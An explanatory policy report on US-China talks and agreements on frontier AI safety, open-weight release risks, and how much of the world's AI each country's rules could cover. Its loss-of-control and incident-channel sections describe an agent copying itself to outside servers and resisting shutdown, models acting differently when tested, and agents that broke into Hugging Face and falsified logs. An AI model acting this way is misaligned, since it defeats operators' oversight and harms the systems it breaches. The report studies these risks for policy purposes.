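# Agreements Between the United States and China on Frontier AI Safety, and What They Cover

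## Frontier models, open weights and kinds of agreement

The United States and China first held government talks on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in 2024, and agreed on further talks in 2026. US companies build most of the world's most capable AI models, while Chinese companies publish the models that people most often download and run themselves. Neither government can write rules for the whole field alone, so some people favour a joint commitment, an undertaking between two states that may be politically or legally binding. Its potential effect depends on how companies build and release AI models, and on what states owe each other under different kinds of agreement.

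### How companies build and release a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever the model makes a mistake. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

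Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge but does little to shape how it behaves. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and rewards good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests such as help with a nerve agent. The developer then builds a product around the model, often with filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and monitors how people use it. A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Its developer can also use it internally before releasing it, so a rule that applies only at release would not cover that period.

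Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Companies often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what they share. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

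### What changes when the weights are public

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes weights itself, which makes the framework's frankness about the drawbacks somewhat more credible. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it can post it again. Because the developer doesn't control those copies, it can offer a repair when it finds a flaw but cannot make anyone install it.

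A developer that releases a model's weights also cannot see how people use copies on other servers. A company that runs a closed model, by contrast, can notice an account that asks, over several days, for the components of a cyberattack, and can close the account.

Safeguards also offer limited protection once a model's weights are released. Filters are part of the developer's service and are not included with the weights. Trained refusals are built into the weights, but further training can remove them. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. In other work, training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Licence terms are weak too. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations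 of Chinese military use.

Developers can build a more durable safeguard by removing hazardous material from the data before pre-training, because later users cannot restore an ability the model never acquired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that this can be up to ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, but may weaken useful abilities. The Chinese company Tencent says it removed material on how to carry out cyberattacks from the training data of its Hy4 model, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). However, a user can still supply the missing knowledge in a document or through a search tool.

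A model's size also partly limits who can modify it. CafeF reports that the download of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, is about 1.56 terabytes and that running it requires a server with around eight specialised Nvidia cards. Few people can retrain a model of that size, but one well-equipped team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else.

A derivative model is one that somebody makes by further training or altering a published open-weight model. Most derivatives are harmless and many are useful. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that was released in Singapore and builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights also let a hospital keep patient data on its own machines and let researchers study a model's internal workings. Both governments promote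 open models for such reasons. In the Singapore case, a Chinese company did the expensive training and an organisation in a third country shaped the product. It remains unclear who should answer for harm from a modified model.

Through distillation, developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights. They train a "student" model on the answers of the stronger "teacher". Someone might also steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. A government that regulates a closed model can still order changes after release, but with an open-weight model it has to act before publication, because the developer has little control over the model afterwards.

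### The main developers in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three US companies with the best-known frontier models, all released new flagship models in November 2026. These models are all closed, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the companies' own announcements. However, OpenAI publishes the weights of its gpt-oss series, and Google publishes those of its Gemma series.

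Other US companies have moved towards open release. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judges that Meta's Muse Spark Open became the strongest American open-weight model by a clear margin in October, though he still places it behind the best Chinese ones. The chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection released open models that month, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. Amazon followed with its first open model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026).

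Most of the leading Chinese developers publish weights, but a company's policy can change from one model to the next. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, announced in August that it would publish the weights of its then flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. Three months later it kept the next flagship closed. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* describes this as a return to closed models, and the Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* adds that smaller versions were to follow. A list like the one below therefore goes out of date quickly.

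| Developer | Recent model | Can outsiders download it? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | No | TecAdmin |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | No | TecAdmin |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Neon | No | TecAdmin |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | Yes | Lambert |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes, twelve days after launch | CafeF |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen4-Max | No | The Straits Times |
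| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1-Flash | Yes | CafeF |
| Z.AI (China) | GLM-5.3 | Yes, after vetted partners had tested it | Tse and colleagues |
| Tencent (China) | Hy4 | Preview only; final version promised | OhmyNews |
| Baidu (China) | ERNIE 5.5 Flash | Base version, before any training for chat | CafeF |

Elon Musk's xAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance are also large developers. By 2025 both had published the weights of some older or smaller models.

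### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with a model's help. For example, a gang could download a model, train away its refusals and have it write code to break into a hospital's network. If strict rules cover only some models, the gang may use an unregulated one instead. This movement of risky use or development from regulated to unregulated models is called leakage.

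An accident is unintended harm from a model that fails in use. For example, a clinic might train a downloaded model on its patient letters and unknowingly weaken the model's safety training, so that it later recommends a dangerous dose. Tse and colleagues report that ordinary, harmless training data can weaken safety training. The clinic's government has some control over this risk wherever the weights came from, because it can regulate clinics. It has less control over a flaw in a base model used in thousands of products across many countries.

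Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. For example, an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, might be doing research for its developer when it copies itself to outside servers and keeps running after staff try to shut it down. Tests may give poor warning of this, since models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test. If the most capable systems pose the danger first, it may arise inside the company that built them, in which case the law of that company's home country matters most. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, but they say they will revise the list if the evidence changes.

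### Kinds of agreement, from the weakest to the strongest

A contact channel is the kind of agreement that requires the least of a state. For AI, it would be an incident channel, a fixed line through which one state warns the other of a serious AI incident. Each side must keep the line working and have someone to answer it, and perhaps must also warn the other when something goes wrong. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline on this principle in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A state that fails to answer loses some trust but little else. When a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart, and Washington could only complain.

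A regular dialogue also commits both states to attend meetings. Officials explain their rules and compare concerns, but neither state has to change anything at home. A state can still stay away over an unrelated dispute, as China did in July 2024 when it suspended arms-control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan.

Parallel action consists of similar safety measures that each state takes for its own reasons, not in exchange for the other's. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper give an example in a 2026 opinion piece for The Wire China. China's internet regulator has urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests open models, including DeepSeek's, for unsafe behaviour. Either state can drop its measure without breaking a promise to the other. Parallel action ranks above a dialogue only because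 it can affect actual models.

In a political commitment, a state promises something specific, usually through a public statement by its leader, but the promise has no legal force. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. US officials later accused China of breaking the promise. They could protest, prosecute individual hackers under US law or withdraw the US promise, but they had no legal claim against China under the pledge.

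A binding treaty gives each state a legal claim to the other's compliance. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state must carry out a treaty in good faith and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. If one party to a two-country treaty commits a serious breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. No international court can hear the case unless both states have accepted its jurisdiction, so the injured side's main remedy is to stop complying too. This remedy is awkward for a safety treaty because it removes the protection both sides wanted.

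Loke and Casper would start low on this scale, with a technical working group that might later produce shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. They see no need to begin with a treaty. Any form of agreement would bind governments, but companies train the models, so a state that promises safety tests before release needs the legal power to impose them. Testing under the US executive order of June 2026 on frontier models is voluntary, according to The Wire China, so under that order the US government could promise only the tests that its companies agree to undergo.

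### What a rule can reach

If the United States alone required every frontier model to pass a safety test before release, the rule would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including the services they sell abroad, and to Meta's decisions about which weights to publish. US law could also restrict American companies that host Chinese models. But it could not stop Moonshot AI from publishing weights in Beijing, or control a copy that someone in Brazil has already downloaded. A Chinese rule would bind Moonshot AI and Alibaba, but the same limits would apply to its control over American weights.

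A rule binding both countries would apply to new releases from every developer in the table. It would miss weights that are already public, many derivative models from third countries, and developers based elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. A rule's coverage is the share of a given risk, or of the models that cause it, that the rule reaches. How much of each risk would a rule in one country cover, and how much more would a rule binding both cover?

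## What the United States and China have agreed so far

The two governments have not agreed on any rule that binds developers in both countries. Nothing they have agreed requires OpenAI, Moonshot AI or any other company to test a model, delay its release or keep its weights private. Between May 2024 and November 2026, they held one round of AI talks that produced no results, made a promise about nuclear weapons, opened a new dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel. They also reached an understanding on military AI that only American officials seem to have described in public.

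### Geneva and Lima, 2024

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California in November 2023, they agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials held them in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, and a Foreign Ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans explained how they approached AI risk and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry.

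The day's talks produced no joint statement, project or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. US officials called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both sides signalled interest in continuing. The next government session on AI came 28 months later. It was the first under Donald Trump's second administration, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

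Neither government has fully explained in public why there was no second round under Biden. The most likely reason is that the delegations wanted different things. Washington wanted a technical conversation about dangerous uses and would not bargain over its chip export controls, while Beijing regarded those controls as the main problem. Biden's officials left office in January 2025 without setting up anything their successors had to maintain. The Geneva meeting never led to a regular dialogue, and it covered no particular model or use.

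The two presidents were more specific in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. Both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said, in weaker terms, that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. Politico called the result an "Agreement on AI and Nukes" in its headline, according to a footnote in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

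The commitment made in Lima is political, and it covers only the use of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons, whatever model a military uses. The United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human "in the loop", so only China's commitment was new.

The commitment does not extend to early warning or target planning. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, the commitment would still be met, because a human made the decision. It also came with no means of verification, and it would not require any company to change a frontier model.

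### The Beijing summit of May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to *ai for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026), a June article from the Chinese state-media outlet People's Daily Online. Some websites have made the much larger claim that the outcome was a signed safety pact.

Later reports don't support the claim that the two presidents signed a safety pact in May. In July, officials had still not set a date for the first session, according to the Washington Examiner. On 21 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that he hoped the two sides would start discussing protocols to reach a common view of the main AI risks, the Hong Kong Economic Journal reported. Their governments would probably not have needed to start that work in September if the presidents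 had signed a pact in May.

In May, the two countries agreed to open a dialogue but did not specify which models or uses it would cover. Relations were still not especially warm. In the same June article, People's Daily Online accused US institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry after the summit.

### The Washington texts of September 2026

Trade negotiators ran the dialogue, which finally began in the week of Xi's state visit to Washington. The two countries' economic teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng agreed to set up an AI dialogue under their existing trade consultations and held its first session, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for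 global governance* later described the November talks as the first, but both governments called them the "next" exchange.

Putting Bessent and He in charge has practical advantages, since they already talk often and report to their presidents. But neither is an AI specialist, and a trade dispute could easily push AI off their agenda. They spoke by video with the US Trade Representative on 6 November. Xinhua's readout, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), is entirely about trade, including a Chinese complaint about new US restrictions, and does not mention AI.

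The White House published its summary of the summit, titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's State Council published its own summary the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
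| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

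The most visible difference is what each side calls the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both countries had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead, but the Chinese passage keeps "AI". A Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing respects the American wording but did not adopt it, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

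The two versions probably have the same scope, although the American one uses the term "superintelligence." Researchers normally reserve that term for AI far beyond human ability, which does not exist yet, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general.

The dates also differ slightly. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides would meet before the end of November. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

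Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue and a contact channel, the two least demanding kinds of agreement. Neither government undertook to test models or restrict their release, and neither distinguished open-weight models from closed ones. Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent suggested later talks might cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Those would be sensible subjects because both countries have frontier developers, but nothing in the September passages commits either side to an outcome on them.

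Trump had not been aiming for much more. Before the summit, he wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. According to Al Bayan, Trump told reporters afterwards that China wanted to halt American progress and that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

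Separately from the AI channel, the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the results might already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

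### What the incident channel still lacks

Less is publicly known about the AI channel than about the 1963 hotline to which commentators have compared it. For the hotline, Washington and Moscow signed a memorandum that specified the cable route and the teleprinters, and each promised to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. The United States and China have made public only an agreement to establish the AI channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

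Seven weeks later, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, although Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The threshold is the hardest of these gaps to fill. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already broken into the model-hosting site Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

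Neither victim was Chinese, so Washington would have had no duty to tell Beijing about either case if the threshold is damage inside the other country. If the threshold is a serious loss of control anywhere, Washington would probably have had to report both. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His version would be easier to apply than Triolo's, but it would miss an agent that escapes and is caught before it does any damage. Other developers would want to know about such an escape.

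Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the reports, perhaps in the existing safety institutes. Without such rules, a government could pass on only what it happened to find out.

Bessent's phrase about each side's own models is also hard to apply to open-weight models. If an agent running in Texas on a downloaded copy of a Chinese model attacked a power company, American investigators would probably know well before anyone in Beijing. A derivative model built in a third country would be even harder to assign to either side.

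Neither government has said what should happen after an alert arrives. The recipient might need technical details to protect its own networks, and the sender may not want to reveal how its most capable systems failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. But a warning that a model has escaped human control is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it, and it isn't yet clear whether that person would be a technician, a diplomat or a Treasury official.

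People on the Chinese side seem to see the same gaps. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account with links to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary proposes that they define a "major risk" and serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what should happen when someone fails to report. The last item would create a duty to report, with consequences for failing to do so, rather than just a contact line. This is a commentator's proposal, and Washington has not publicly accepted it.

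### Testing practices, and the arrangement with Britain

Bessent's prepared remarks to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York on 10 November were the nearest the talks had come to the safety of frontier models themselves. He said he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also expected them to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

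The exchange of testing practices was still only an expectation. Officials would describe how they test models, but neither government would get access to the other's models, and the exchange would not create a common standard that models must meet. It could still be useful because testers in both countries have to deal with models that behave differently when they detect a test, and sharing a method for catching this reveals little about anyone's products. Test questions on pathogens or cyberattacks would be harder to share because they can reveal dangerous knowledge.

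The United States has done much more on AI safety with Britain than with China. On 1 April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum under which their AI safety institutes would develop tests together, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. By the end of that year the institutes had jointly tested two American models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before their release. The companies gave them access voluntarily.

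Both institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a wider technology deal in September 2025, the US and UK governments promised that the institutes would keep working together, but Washington paused the deal three months later over trade disagreements. The 2024 memorandum does not appear to have ended, but it is less clear how much joint testing the institutes still do.

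The memorandum, like the September texts, is not a treaty, but it is more substantial because staff on both sides have tested actual models with the developers' cooperation. Chinese developers are not part of the arrangement. The institutes can test a Chinese open-weight model once its weights are public, as the American centre has done with DeepSeek's models, but by then a bad result can no longer affect the decision to publish.

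### Shenzhen and the understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That account does not mention military AI.

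Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The evidence for the military agreement is therefore one cabinet member's account. Xi's line about human control is consistent with that account but much vaguer.

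Bessent also described the agreement in two ways that don't match. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes. Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a general approved an attack by drones that choose their own targets, the attack would break the first version of the agreement but might well comply with the second.

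TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would have to decide which operations count as major and how much a human must do. The second question matters because a commander who approves every AI recommendation within seconds has little control over the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can, and that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

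Both countries want more military AI. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Whether the plan conflicts with the Shenzhen understanding depends on the missing definitions.

If Beijing confirmed Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding would count as a political commitment, and a broader one than Lima because it would cover conventional as well as nuclear weapons. For now it is weaker than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which both governments endorsed. The Shenzhen understanding covers only military uses, so it would not apply to a model a company released, with or without its weights, until a military used it.

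Trump announced at a White House press conference on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He had also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. The White House did not respond to a request for more detail before Frudd's article appeared. At the APEC summit, Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The two positions are compatible if the guardrails are light and apply only to these two countries, but Trump has not named a specific rule.

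The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in the AI passages of the September texts or in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, so there is no good reason to treat it as agreed language.

### The missing November session and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place, as neither government seems to have announced by 4 December that it had. The exact date comes from 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese newspaper group United Daily News, which put the exchange on 27 November and said that both sides had confirmed the date. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for that month.

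No exchange between the two governments about recent AI incidents, safety practices or each side's view of the risks has become public. Experts told VOA before the summit that an initial exchange on these subjects would be enough to show that both governments were serious. Washington might argue that the leaders' meeting of 19 November was the exchange. The Korea Times had read the White House's September wording that way, and Xi did raise AI safety in Shenzhen. But the presidents also discussed trade and Taiwan, and their conversation is a poor substitute for the technical work that the incident channel needs.

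In a Caixin opinion piece, Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing, beyond the channel itself, is what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from managing accidents to preventing them, and each government would need rules of its own to offer.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff cuts and a decision on the tariff truce's future appear to be on hold until then, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The report lists no AI item. Bessent said he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

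## How much each country's rules would cover

A US rule could reach the developer of every model that has set a capability record since 2023, but the developers behind only about a quarter of new models built from open weights. A Chinese rule would have nearly the opposite reach. People who disagree about how much of the world's AI each country could regulate are therefore often citing figures for different things.

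### How to calculate coverage

Coverage is a weighted sum. For each country, take the share of downloads, models or users that its developers account for, and multiply it by the fraction of that share the rule reaches. Then add up the results:

coverage = (US share × fraction reached) + (Chinese share × fraction reached) + (other countries' share × fraction reached)

In February 2026, about 70% of new derivative models had a Chinese base model, 26% had an American one, and 4% had a European one. A US rule that reached every American base model and no others would cover 26% of new derivative models. A Chinese rule that reached every Chinese base model and no others would cover about 70%, and a joint rule that reached both groups would cover about 96%.

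These figures are upper limits, because a real rule would have exemptions and would come too late for weights that are already public. The White House's voluntary framework, for example, provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed frontier models but reportedly leaves out open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If so, it covers none of the 26%.

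### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the most detailed count of open-weight models. It tracks about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026, excluding image generators and other models that don't produce text. It assigns each model to the United States, China or Europe based on where its developer is headquartered.

By March 2026 these models had 2.04 billion downloads. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of them (56%), American models for 723 million (35%) and European models for 163 million (8%). China had overtaken the United States the previous summer. In the final twelve months, the Chinese share of downloads was about 62%.

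The date of the overtaking is less certain than the lead. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but added raw monthly counts from August, so some of the later growth may be noise.

Loke and Casper gave a lower figure in The Wire China, writing that 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies. Hugging Face (2026) gave the same percentage in its spring review, as the Chinese share of downloads over the past year. The US share was 36.5%, according to daily.dev's summary of that review, *China is winning the open source AI race*.

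Over nearly the same twelve months, the Chinese share was 62% in one count and 41% in the other. Much of the difference comes from which models each count includes. Hugging Face hosts more than two million public models of every kind, many of them from individuals or from countries that Lambert and Brand leave out. Over a fifth of the downloads in its count went to models that were neither American nor Chinese.

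That doesn't explain the whole difference. Counting only the two countries, China's share is 53% on Hugging Face's figures and 66% on Lambert and Brand's. The remaining gap probably comes from older or more specialised American models, such as those that sort or search text. The 41% is the better figure for everything on the site, but Lambert and Brand's count is more useful for the general-purpose language models that a safety rule would mostly target.

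Neither count measures users. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers counts once, while an automated test that fetches the same model every night counts 365 times a year. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that coding agents have become another direct source of traffic. China blocks Hugging Face, so many people there presumably get their models from domestic sites such as ModelScope, and the counts miss those downloads.

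Lambert and Brand found the same trend in the other usage data they could obtain. This makes China's lead credible, though the percentages may still be imprecise.

Downloads are also weak evidence about frontier models, since about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's count went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. By late May 2026, a single Qwen model with 2 billion parameters had about 207 million downloads, while the ten most downloaded models with more than 250 billion parameters had about 119 million combined.

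An exemption for small models could greatly reduce a rule's coverage. If the threshold were 10 billion parameters and models below it made up three quarters of each country's downloads, a joint rule would cover only about 23% of all downloads, a quarter of the 92% that the United States and China account for together.

The ten models in the largest class are closer to what such a rule would target. Eight are Chinese and account for 79% of the group's downloads. The other two are versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024.

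China's lead is larger still among new derivative models. Hugging Face lets people who upload a derivative name the model it came from, and Lambert and Brand used these labels to trace each one to its base model. They excluded derivatives with five downloads or fewer and copies merely converted to run on a home computer. The share with a Chinese base model rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The European share peaked at 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's early models were popular, and then fell to 4%.

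Almost all of the Chinese share comes from Alibaba. Its Qwen family accounted for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026, compared with 11% for Meta's Llama. A Chinese rule that applied only to Alibaba would therefore have had nearly the same maximum coverage as one that applied to every Chinese developer.

The percentages show where the base model came from. The person who altered it may live anywhere, so a Chinese rule could affect most of these derivatives only through the base model. The joint ceiling of 96% is also slightly too high, because the count has no category for developers outside the three regions, such as those in South Korea or the Gulf.

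### The models people run

A downloaded model may never be used, so it helps to look at how much text models process. OpenRouter is an online marketplace through which customers send requests to many models. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Lambert and Brand found that, among open models on OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, reaching 72.7% in January 2026.

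On this measure, a US-only rule that applied only to American models would cover at most 27%. A rule that also applied to American hosting companies could cover more. If half the use of Chinese models took place on American servers, which is only an assumption, the US rule would cover 27% + (73% × 0.5), or about 64%.

The OpenRouter figures are the least stable of those considered here. OpenRouter is one marketplace, and it gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most used open models each month. A single popular release can change the shares a lot. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, was processing 27.2% of the tokens by January. Meta's share fell from 37.4% to zero in seven months. The figures also leave out closed models and customers who run models on their own machines.

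*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, August 2026) offers a way around the last problem, at least for scientists. Dunivin searched 21 million research articles for the names of language models, then trained classifiers to separate papers whose authors had used a model in their research from those that only mentioned one or had used it to polish the text. This left about 157,000 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

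Papers whose authors used only one family of models are the most informative here, because those authors had to choose. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of them chose an open-weight family. Chinese families made up 60.5% of those open-weight choices, and Qwen alone made up half.

Among open-weight models alone, a Chinese rule would again cover more of the papers' choices than an American one. But another 44.2% of the papers used OpenAI's closed GPT models, and about 10% used Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. With these included, American models account for at least 66% of the papers and Chinese models for about 27%. The American figure is a minimum because some of the smaller model families have no stated country.

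The result also depends on where researchers work. After adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with an author at a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. A Chinese rule would therefore cover much less of what scientists elsewhere use than the overall average suggests.

Unlike Dunivin, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese and American researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. The findings probably differ because Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues traced references to models more broadly, while Dunivin tried to isolate actual use. Dunivin's figures are the better guide here because a rule matters for the models people use.

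Jin and colleagues also searched US patents, which hardly mention Chinese models. They think patents understate the use of these models, because companies have legal and political reasons not to name them. American companies' own researchers do discuss Chinese models in their papers. If patents did reflect actual use, Chinese rules would be almost irrelevant to American commercial invention.

Scientists are an imperfect proxy for other users because they care more than most people about being able to inspect a model, and their papers appear months after the work. Nobody has published a comparable count for hospitals, software companies or criminals.

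### The most capable models

The research organisation Epoch AI ranks models by capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single score. Every model that has ranked first since 2023 was developed in the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

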